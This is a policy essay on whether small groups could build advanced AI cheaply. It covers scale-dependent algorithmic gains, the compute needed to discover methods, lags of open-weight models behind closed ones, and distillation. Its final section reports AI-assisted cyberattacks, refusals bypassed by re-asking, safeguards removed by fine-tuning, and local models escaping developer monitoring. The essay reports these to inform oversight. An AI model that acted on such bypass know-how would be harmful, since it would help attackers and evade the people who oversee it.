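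Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for a notable model in 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain and the Chinchilla correction a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else gives 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold. Better chips alone would have given about a 32-fold gain over ten years.

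These results also imply that measured efficiency can grow steadily without new methods. If developers stopped inventing methods and only trained larger Transformers every year, their efficiency would still appear to grow by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but it wouldn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer. A small group that already uses Transformers and can't afford larger runs would gain nothing from this apparent progress.

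### How much weight the small models can bear

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about 1/14,000 as many as the largest Llama 3 model. The final set of runs took three days on eight V100s, an older data-centre chip. The figure of 3,360 therefore depends on extending curves from runs of around 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. In all these cases, most of the gain comes from the scale-dependent changes, so the finding about who benefits is more certain than the total.

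The extrapolation could still be wrong if the LSTM was badly tuned. Researchers have put much more effort into scaling up Transformers than LSTMs, so a better recipe for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Translation results in the original Transformer paper allow a partial check at medium scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used these results to estimate a 20- to 50-fold advantage for the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The best rival system for English to German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The extrapolation may therefore be somewhat too steep, but the advantage at this scale is clearly larger than the 7.9-fold seen in the smallest models.

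Sanderson and colleagues also trained small language models of two sizes. Improvements they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Those they expected to depend on scale made the smaller models worse and only about broke even as the models grew. These results broadly agree with Gundlach and colleagues', but Sanderson and colleagues stress that small developers still gain something, and conclude that hardware restrictions can't stop all progress. That is true, but at a rate of threefold a year, a 3.5-fold gain equals only slightly more than a year of progress.

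Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute. Reward-based training, which taught models to reason, may also depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from rewards. Nobody has measured this cleanly, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

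Better data, by contrast, may favour small groups. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain most from carefully selected text because they have little capacity for anything else, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Small groups can also download the datasets for free. However, large developers also pay for expert-written data that nobody else can download, and the experiment did not include such data.

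Even with public data, progress at this scale was slow. The best recipe and dataset of 2025 together were about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year. The models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and different data might have worked better for a programming test.

### Cheap GPT-2s and tiny puzzle solvers

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is the best-known evidence that small groups can catch up. Willison quotes Karpathy's figure of a 600-fold fall over seven years. Contributors have since shortened the training run from three hours to about two, mainly by changing the training data. At the same rental price, that makes the fall nearly 900-fold.

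The fall in cost is much larger than the improvement in methods. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* attributes the fall to better chips, software, algorithms and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes 40-fold over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, to algorithms and data together. That is close to Patel and Han's result and far below the estimates of 10- or 60-fold. The 40-fold figure comes from a guess at how the fall divides among its causes, so the agreement with Patel and Han is only suggestive.

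GPT-2's level is also a low target. The documentation for nanochat, Karpathy's training program, compares the model it produces to a "kindergartener". A server with eight H100s could train more than 4,000 such models in a year, but no number of them would equal one model that can do research. The cost of reaching a more recent model's level could fall faster or slower than the cost of reaching GPT-2's.

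The record is more useful as evidence about whether small experiments lead to methods that work in larger models. Karpathy tests most ideas on models that train in minutes, and reports that many of them, but not all, carry over. He once let an AI agent search for improvements. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, it found 20 on a 12-layer model, and together they made training a 24-layer model about 11% more efficient. Both models are tiny by large developers' standards, so this doesn't test whether the improvements carry over to models of the size those developers train, which matters most. An improvement whose benefit depends on scale may look useless in a small experiment, and a group that can only run small experiments would probably discard it.

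The Tiny Recursive Model, the seven-million-parameter puzzle solver described at the start, is a more extreme case. It repeatedly revises its draft answer, so it gets many steps of computation from few parameters. Eight H100s could train one in about a day, so a small group could try hundreds of full-size variants a year, which nobody can do with large language models.

But the comparison with language models exaggerates how efficient the method is. The tiny network was trained only to solve puzzles, while the language models also learned to write programs, translate and answer questions about law, and hardly any of their training compute was for the puzzles. A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods at the same task, and nobody would train a large language model just to solve ARC puzzles. The tiny network also did far worse on the harder version of the test, so its ability didn't carry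 over well even to similar puzzles.

Showing that recursion threatens the lead of large developers would require training a recursive network on broad data and finding that it still needed far less compute. So far, the result is a reason to worry about narrow systems. If a dangerous task resembles a puzzle, with clear inputs and a definite answer, a small group might need only a good idea and a few days on rented chips.

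### From 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP

Eight H100s running for a year provide about 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the European Union's threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until eight chips can do in a year what now takes 10²⁵ FLOP is

years = log 100 ÷ log r

A 100-fold gain takes 4.2 years if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.1 years if they improve 60-fold. These figures hold only if a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for everyone. If new methods instead improve on today's as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the gain grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, so it is about six times as large at 10²⁵ FLOP as at 10²³. When the small group's gain reaches 100-fold, the large developer's has reached about 600-fold. If the published rates describe large developers' gains, the small group has to wait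 log 600 ÷ log r years, where r is the factor by which methods improve each year.

| Fall in compute each year | Wait if everyone gains equally | Wait if gains grow with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Scale-dependence lengthens every wait by about 40%. The real effect could be larger, because rates measured directly at small scale are lower than any in the table. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every seven months for developers whose training runs kept growing. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain would take about seven years, though nearly all the progress behind this estimate came from the one-off switch to the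 Transformer. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, it would take about ten years.

These longer waits are probably overestimates for a group with 10²³ FLOP. Such a group has at least 10,000 times the compute in either calculation, so it would gain more from scale-dependent methods. It could also replace its chips. If the same money buys 30% more computing each year, the rate Byrnes uses, the 4.2-year wait shrinks to 3.4 years and the ten-year wait to about six and a half. For a group that trains from scratch without copying from a larger model, three to seven years seems more plausible than one. A group that can distil a large developer's model might need only a year or two.

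However, progress may not be steady. Gundlach and colleagues found long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of design, and another such change could suddenly shorten the time until small-scale advanced AI is possible. The change would help a small group most if its gain didn't depend on scale, as Byrnes expects of a brain-like method. The Transformer is the only change of that size in these experiments, and it helped large developers far more than small ones.

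If most future improvements are also scale-dependent, a limit on the largest training runs would hold back small groups for longer than the usual threefold estimate implies. Forethought adds that trying to slow research while training runs keep growing would work less well, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method grows with the runs. It becomes so large that even a poor implementation outperforms the old method, and developers would almost certainly notice.

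## How much compute past inventions took

Another design change as large as the Transformer could come from a company with a data centre or from a student with a gaming card. Which is more likely depends on how much compute it takes to discover a better method. Overseeing large developers could slow the search for a compute-light method if discovery needs a data centre, but if a few chips and a good idea are enough, regulators won't see much of the search.

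### The search argument

A regulator has little hope of containing a method that runs on ten chips once it has been published. The search for the method may be easier to slow, because finding a method can take far more compute than using it. For example, researchers looking for a brain-like algorithm might have today's large models propose designs, then test thousands of them automatically. A limit on compute would slow both steps and so could delay the discovery, though it would do almost nothing afterwards.

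If compute is the only thing holding the search up, the delay is easy to calculate:

years to discovery = trials needed × compute per trial ÷ compute available per year

Halving the available compute doubles the wait if researchers only lack the chips to test their ideas, but it makes no difference if they lack the right idea. *Foom & Doom 1* gives an example from statistics. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework without needing a data centre.

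The compute per trial also determines who a regulator would have to limit. If each trial takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, eight H100s can run 10,000 trials a year, so thousands of small groups could continue the search without the large developers. If each trial takes 10²⁴ FLOP, eight H100s would need ten years to run one, so only large developers could do the search.

### Thirty-six inventions

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. They include new network designs, ways of splitting text into tokens, and ways of spreading training across many chips. For each innovation, Barnett added up the estimated FLOP needed to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded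 the speed of the hardware where the paper gave enough detail. Nine of the 36 took negligible FLOP, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested in a few training steps.

The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight P100s, an older data-centre chip. Eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours for about $80 at the rental price used earlier, and a gaming card could do it in under five days. Almost any university department could have afforded the original experiments.

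Barnett then counted how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody could use more total operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 (roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP), and about half if nobody could use more hardware than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

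The experiments grew quickly over the decade that average covers. Excluding the nine innovations that took almost no compute, the FLOP used to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold a year, but computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more. All eight innovations from 2024 in Barnett's list would have exceeded the GPT-2 cap, and five took more FLOP than eight H100s can supply in a year.

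If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and those that need real training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. Those caps would still be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The table shows how many research projects of each size a small and a large cluster could complete in a year.

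| Compute per project | Example | On 8 H100s | On 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | The Transformer paper | 2,500 | 3 million |
| 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | A project at the GPT-2 cap | 50 | 63,000 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | DeepSeek's 2024 design for using only some parameters on each token | Fewer than 1 | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The median projected for 2028 | 1 in ten years | 130 |

A cap on hardware would limit small-scale AI less than Barnett's overall result suggests. Most of the innovations it would have blocked are techniques for spreading training over many chips, which are of little use to a group with eight chips. Of the other innovations whose hardware is known, 12 out of 14 fit on eight H100s. However, Barnett could not find a hardware figure for 13 of the 36 innovations, and most of those 13 used a lot of compute, with ten taking more than 10²² FLOP.

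### What the published experiments leave out

Researchers usually publish the experiments that worked, so Barnett's figures omit failed attempts. This makes little difference for the innovations that took the least compute. Even if inventing the Transformer took a hundred times the reported compute, eight H100s could do all of it in about two weeks. The omission matters much more for the 2024 innovations, because a project reported at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP would take the same machine twelve years if the true total were ten times higher.

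The figures also omit the earlier research that an innovation built on, and most of the later work showing that it was still useful in larger models. The Chinchilla research on how to divide compute between model size and data took about 10²³ FLOP, some 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper, because it had to train many models to see how the best division changed with scale. A small group trying to replicate a large model cheaply would need results like these, but an independent inventor might not. If a dangerous system needs only 10²¹ FLOP, the inventor's first full-size experiment would also show whether the method works.

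Other omissions make a cap look more effective than it would be. The researchers behind the 2024 innovations may have used 10²³ FLOP because they had it, and Barnett points out that people with less would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. He thinks strong caps could also push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and work best in systems that take little compute to train. A cap might then slow AI progress in general while speeding up the kind that leads to small-scale systems. Sastry and colleagues expected reporting thresholds to add little to this incentive, but such thresholds don't affect most research. Limiting everyone to eight chips would change researchers' incentives much more.

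The sample also excludes methods that companies kept secret and the reward-based training behind recent reasoning models. It covers only improvements to one kind of AI, so we can't tell from it what finding a different kind would take. The innovations also took resources other than compute. Companies produced 29 of the 36, and they can pay for skilled researchers even when their experiments use little compute.

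Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and says he would trade some speed in AI progress for safety. His conclusion is more credible because it goes against what an advocate of compute limits would hope to find. He doesn't take it to mean that algorithmic progress is unmanageable, and suggests combining compute limits with other measures, such as legal ones.

### AI agents as a cost of research

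Researchers now use compute to propose and program experiments as well as to run them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the figure at $2,400 a day. The figure thus doubled twice in about three months, and Emberson estimates an even faster recent rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

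These are list prices, which may be well above what the computing costs OpenAI. At $3 an hour for an H100, $2,400 would rent 33 H100s for a day, or pay for the Transformer paper's experiments almost thirty times. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 per researcher. A small group could afford that for one or two people, but not for hundreds.

If agents become necessary for finding new methods, the search argument gets stronger, because the compute per trial in the formula would include the compute used to think of the trial. That could be large even when the experiment is tiny. A group that bought this help from a large developer would also be using the developer's systems, so the developer could look for signs of dangerous research. But a group running open-weight agents on its own or rented chips would avoid that scrutiny.

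The spending doesn't show that agents are necessary, though. Researchers at a company with abundant compute will use agents for routine work that isn't essential, and using agents four times as much may not produce four times as many discoveries. So far, the figures are better evidence that large developers are pulling ahead in research resources than that a small group can't find a good idea.

### Sudden advances in other technologies

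AI research has a short history with few large breakthroughs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden advances in other technologies too. It measured each advance by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention that takes it to 800 completes 100 years of progress in five years, which AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

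AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly moved at least one trend more than a century ahead. About a third of the trends contained such a jump. But the researchers started with inventions that they or others already suspected were sudden, so they regard their result as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rougher estimate of 4 in 50 technologies and suggests that even this may be too high.

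The ten events are more useful to a regulator than the percentages. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes an Egyptian pyramid, an enormous steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a giant German gun from the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor. At least eight of these were large engineering projects that would have been hard to build in secret without a government's help. Only two men made the flight, but they flew a modified bomber that the wartime aircraft industry had made possible.

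This seems to favour watching large projects, but the choice of trends explains part of this pattern. Big projects will set the records for the height of buildings, the size of ships and the length of bridges. A trend in what a person can do with a fixed amount of equipment would be a better guide to small-scale AI, but few of the trends were of that kind.

The superconductor is the closest to an independent invention. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and the standard theory seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, two physicists at an IBM laboratory found one that worked at around that temperature, in an unexpected kind of ceramic. This surprising result from a small team showed other researchers which kind of material to test. Within a year they had found a related one that worked above 90 kelvin, an advance that would have taken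 140 years on the earlier trend, and by 1988 the record was about 125. A compute-light AI method could spread and improve in the same way, and a regulator who first heard of it on publication would have little time to respond. But laboratories could test a new ceramic quickly, and it's unclear whether researchers could test a new learning algorithm as easily.

Two of the trends were in AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years of progress at its earlier rate. One was the rating of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a network called AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet's three inventors trained it on two gaming graphics cards, and much of the field adopted neural networks because of its success. AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with, so not finding a jump is weak evidence that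 there wasn't one. AlexNet is better evidence that a few people with ordinary hardware can change the direction of AI research without producing anything immediately dangerous.

### Chain reactions and Bitcoin

Byrnes says nuclear chain reactions were "arguably" another of the rare sudden breakthroughs, though the case is mixed on Grace's account. For about a thousand years, the best explosives had differed in power by no more than a factor of four for the same weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. They used a new physical phenomenon, and the reaction works only above a critical mass, so no weak early version gave warning. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to share these features.

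However, building the bomb took far more resources than discovering fission. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938 with equipment that fitted on a table, while the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, most of it spent on producing the uranium and plutonium. The analogy supports the claim that a small team can make a momentous discovery, but not that it can exploit the discovery alone. If a new AI method takes little compute to discover but 10²⁵ FLOP to use, overseeing large developers still works. If using it also takes little compute, there is no later, compute-intensive stage for a regulator to control.

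Bitcoin is closer to Byrnes's scenario in this respect. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released it in 2009, and it ran on ordinary computers. Many of its ingredients had been available for years, so it shows that valuable software can go undiscovered for a long time and then come from someone with no obvious resources. Limiting the compute of large companies would not have delayed it. But Bitcoin did not take off suddenly. Early bitcoins were almost worthless, and governments had years to notice the system before it involved much money.

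Byrnes chose these cases to show that such breakthroughs are possible, and they do. They aren't enough to estimate how often such breakthroughs happen, because nobody has listed the valuable ideas that small groups looked for and failed to find.

### A cheap route that has not arrived

Laser enrichment of uranium is one such failure. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and a bomb needs a far higher concentration. Countries usually enrich uranium with large numbers of centrifuges. In principle, a laser tuned to excite only one isotope could separate it in a much smaller plant, which would be easier to hide. Scientists began exploring the idea in the 1970s, but lasers have not displaced centrifuges. The best-known laser methods cost about as much as centrifuges or somewhat more, and also need specialised parts.

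Governments have controlled only some of the relevant research. The authorities would probably investigate anyone explicitly building a laser enrichment system, but academics have remained largely free to invent new lasers and publish the designs. A cheap method may be physically impossible or merely hard to find, or restrictions on the last steps may have discouraged people from looking. Fifty years without success is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, and nobody has proved that enrichment in a basement is impossible.

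For AI, the laser enrichment case suggests that a plausible cheaper method can remain unusable for decades, so a regulator shouldn't abandon controls on the expensive method just because a cheaper one might exist. It gives much less reason to expect the same delay in AI. Very few people want a cheaper way to enrich uranium, while every AI company and many of their customers would profit from a cheaper way to train models. The inventor of a laser method would also still have to build the plant, whereas anyone can copy a program.

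If somebody invented a way to enrich uranium in a basement, they would still need uranium, which governments could control. The nearest equivalent for AI is chips, and a method that needs only ten of them would leave governments very little to control.

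## How capabilities have spread to small machines

Nobody has yet announced a general AI method that needs only ten chips, but small groups can run capable models today because companies with data centres train them and publish the parameters. Several researchers have measured the lag between the best closed models and those anyone can download. Their results are the most direct evidence of how much warning the large developers' models provide.

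### How long the lag is

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured a lag of three months, or seven points, so the gap has changed little.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model that had matched or beaten its score. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. For those 64 days, that level of capability was available only in closed models. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December,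 so by then the best downloadable model was 93 days out of date. This second figure rises daily until somebody releases a better open model. At their release, other leading open models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind.

Open models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts the lag at six to seven months on an index of cybersecurity tests in October 2026. The best open model on that index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

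The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests in July. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

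In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2025, eight months after OpenAI's o1 scored 52. These figures don't cover very small hardware.

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the best closed one on a later version of the same index. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 behind. In August 2025, the best single-chip model in Epoch AI's data was 16 points behind GPT-5 on the earlier version. The two versions use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap for single-chip models has widened, but there is no sign that it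 has narrowed.

| Measurement | Date | What the models were tested on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many general tests | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Many general tests | 93 days, or 64 at release |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and a simulated network | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | August 2025 | General tests, one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

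### Why the measurements differ

Even within one field, such as hacking, the measured lag could be zero or several months, depending on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. GLM-5.3 trailed both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

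Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came close to the same two closed models on popular tests in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested it on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model could not complete the hardest levels. That result is based on only 41 flaws, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, also warns that its estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than those for other models.

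Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use. Epoch AI thinks this is especially likely with small open models. Less popular tests tend to show longer lags. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that in November 2025 METR had found Kimi K2 could complete tasks of about an hour half the time. That put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model almost nine months older.

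The same gap in capability is also a shorter lag when the leaders are moving faster. Mozilla's own estimate shows how this works. It found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is the time closed models take to grow by that ratio:

lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

If the length doubled every 3.9 months, Mozilla's figure for open models, the same ratio would give a lag of only about three months. Defenders would have less time even though the open model would be no better.

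Some of the variation is statistical. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159 that includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Errors that affect all models alike would cancel out in a comparison, but the range is still wider than the eight-point gap. The measured lag also depends on the counting method. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed Kimi K2.6's score in November 2025, so Raschka's method of looking back would put Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind on Epoch AI's scores, compared with the average of four.

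*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues against measuring the whole history with one set of tests, because each test becomes too easy and developers lose interest in it. It divides the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. This time has halved with each era, while the lag measured by Epoch AI has grown slightly. Both can be true because closed developers keep improving their models while others copy the first one, so open developers can copy each breakthrough faster and still be just as far behind the newest model.

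All these comparisons also leave out models that developers have built but not released. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before selling it, and an open model matches it four months after that, the full lag is six months. Officials who test the model when training ends would have six months to prepare, instead of the four they would have if they waited for the public release. Access to unreleased models is therefore one of the more useful things that overseeing large developers could provide.

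### Small to run, expensive to train

Small groups can run models that are only a few months behind those of large developers, but they can't train them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of January 2026. That much computation would take 57 years on eight H100s. Ten thousand H100s could do it in 17 days, at a cost of about $12 million at the rental price used earlier.

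The largest open models are too big for small machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Just holding them would take 18 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $54 an hour to rent. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base, so Raschka's 93 days apply to a group that can afford a few servers or pay a hosting company, not to someone with a gaming computer.

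Models that fit on one gaming card still take a lot of computation to train. Qwen3 30B needs about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so users have to store each parameter in around four bits to fit it into the card's 32 gigabytes. That makes the model easier to run but doesn't reduce the computation needed to train it. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on as much text as the largest Llama 3, about 15 trillion tokens, would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30 years on eight H100s.

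Developers often spend extra compute on training so that a model needs less compute to run. Epoch AI reports that developers of recent open models have used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla research found best for a fixed training budget. For a model of a given size, 20 times the data means 20 times the training compute. The resulting small model is much better than its size would suggest because a company with a large cluster has already done the extra training.

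Nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list of those that run on a single graphics card come from companies such as Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, LG and OpenAI. The few from universities or small groups, such as Stanford's s1-32B and Nous Research's DeepHermes, adapt a model that a company had already trained.

The lags are therefore strong evidence about how soon small groups can reuse models that large companies publish. A small group can run a model nearly as good as last year's best on a gaming graphics card, or this autumn's best on a few servers, provided at least one well-funded company keeps publishing its models. If all such companies stopped, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but the lag would grow by one day for each day without a new release.

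The same data are weaker evidence that developers can replicate existing capabilities with much less compute. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored slightly higher in December 2025 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in February, with 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compared with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵. A 7.5-fold reduction in ten months is about 11-fold a year, close to the tenfold that Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed for algorithmic progress in general. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and Z.ai may have learned from other companies' models. Its training run would also take 44 years on eight H100s, which is far too large for a small group, so these figures show one sizeable company catching up with another.

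The lags, whether short or long, provide almost no evidence about whether someone will independently invent a new method that needs little compute. These models are all language models of the familiar kind, and their developers mostly improved on known methods.

### How much followers depend on distillation

Some of these companies may be relying on distillation from the closed models they compete with. In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another model, the teacher, usually discards the answers that fail some check, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest as it would ordinary text. This needs only the teacher's answers, so a paying customer can do it without the teacher's parameters. It is much cheaper than reward-based training because the teacher has already found the good answers.

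Epoch AI's data on small models show how much distillation can add. Qwen2.5 32B answered 47% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. The distilled model scored 62%, as high as OpenAI's o1-mini had four months earlier. Distillation made the final training step cheap, but it didn't lower the cost of developing Qwen and R1, which both came from companies with large clusters.

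It is much harder to find out how far the leading open developers depend on closed models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Forkast reports that Anthropic had already complained publicly about some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Even if the accusations are true, we can't tell from the number of accounts how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without them.

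The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because closed developers try to stop their models from helping with attacks, so their outputs would contain few examples of hacking for another model to be trained on. If so, distilled models would be furthest behind in the skills that closed developers restrict most, and those restrictions would help keep dangerous capabilities out of open models.

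But Moonshot closed much of this gap within months. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without restrictions on hacking material solved 90.5%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in later training, including much more reward-based training. Moonshot could therefore probably have gained most of this ability through reward-based training, though nobody outside the company knows whether it also used another model's outputs.

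Skill may also explain how well followers do. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest reason for Z.ai's success is that the company, whose line of models goes back to 2021, is very good at its work. Cloutier and colleagues say that followers work out what the leader did and reproduce it, using distillation to speed this up.

If followers depend heavily on distillation, a regulator could lengthen the lag by getting closed developers to detect and block it, because every question passes through their servers. If followers don't depend on it heavily, blocking it would achieve little. Either way, the measured lag is a poor guide to how quickly a group could catch up without access to the leading models. A small group can also distil from an open model on its own machines, where no developer can see it.

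### What attackers have done with cheap models

There is now evidence of harm from reuse. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers took software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences and combined it with cheap open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. The software lets an AI agent carry out an attack with little supervision. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

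The change was sudden. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that AI was helping to find (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But open models had already played a part in at least one serious case. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

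AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to the NCSC, the attackers didn't exploit any new kinds of weakness, and their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do before. A model only has to be good enough to do this kind of harm, so it matters little exactly how far it lags behind the best closed model. Price may matter more. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

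Safeguards in open models do little to discourage attackers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even reliable refusals would be no great obstacle, since anyone with the parameters can remove them with further training.

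The NCSC's account doesn't distinguish attacks that use open models from attacks that use resold access, although oversight could affect only the second kind. A large developer can look for suspicious use of resold access and cut it off, and a regulator can require the developer to try, but when an open model runs on an attacker's own chips, nobody else can monitor it or shut it off.

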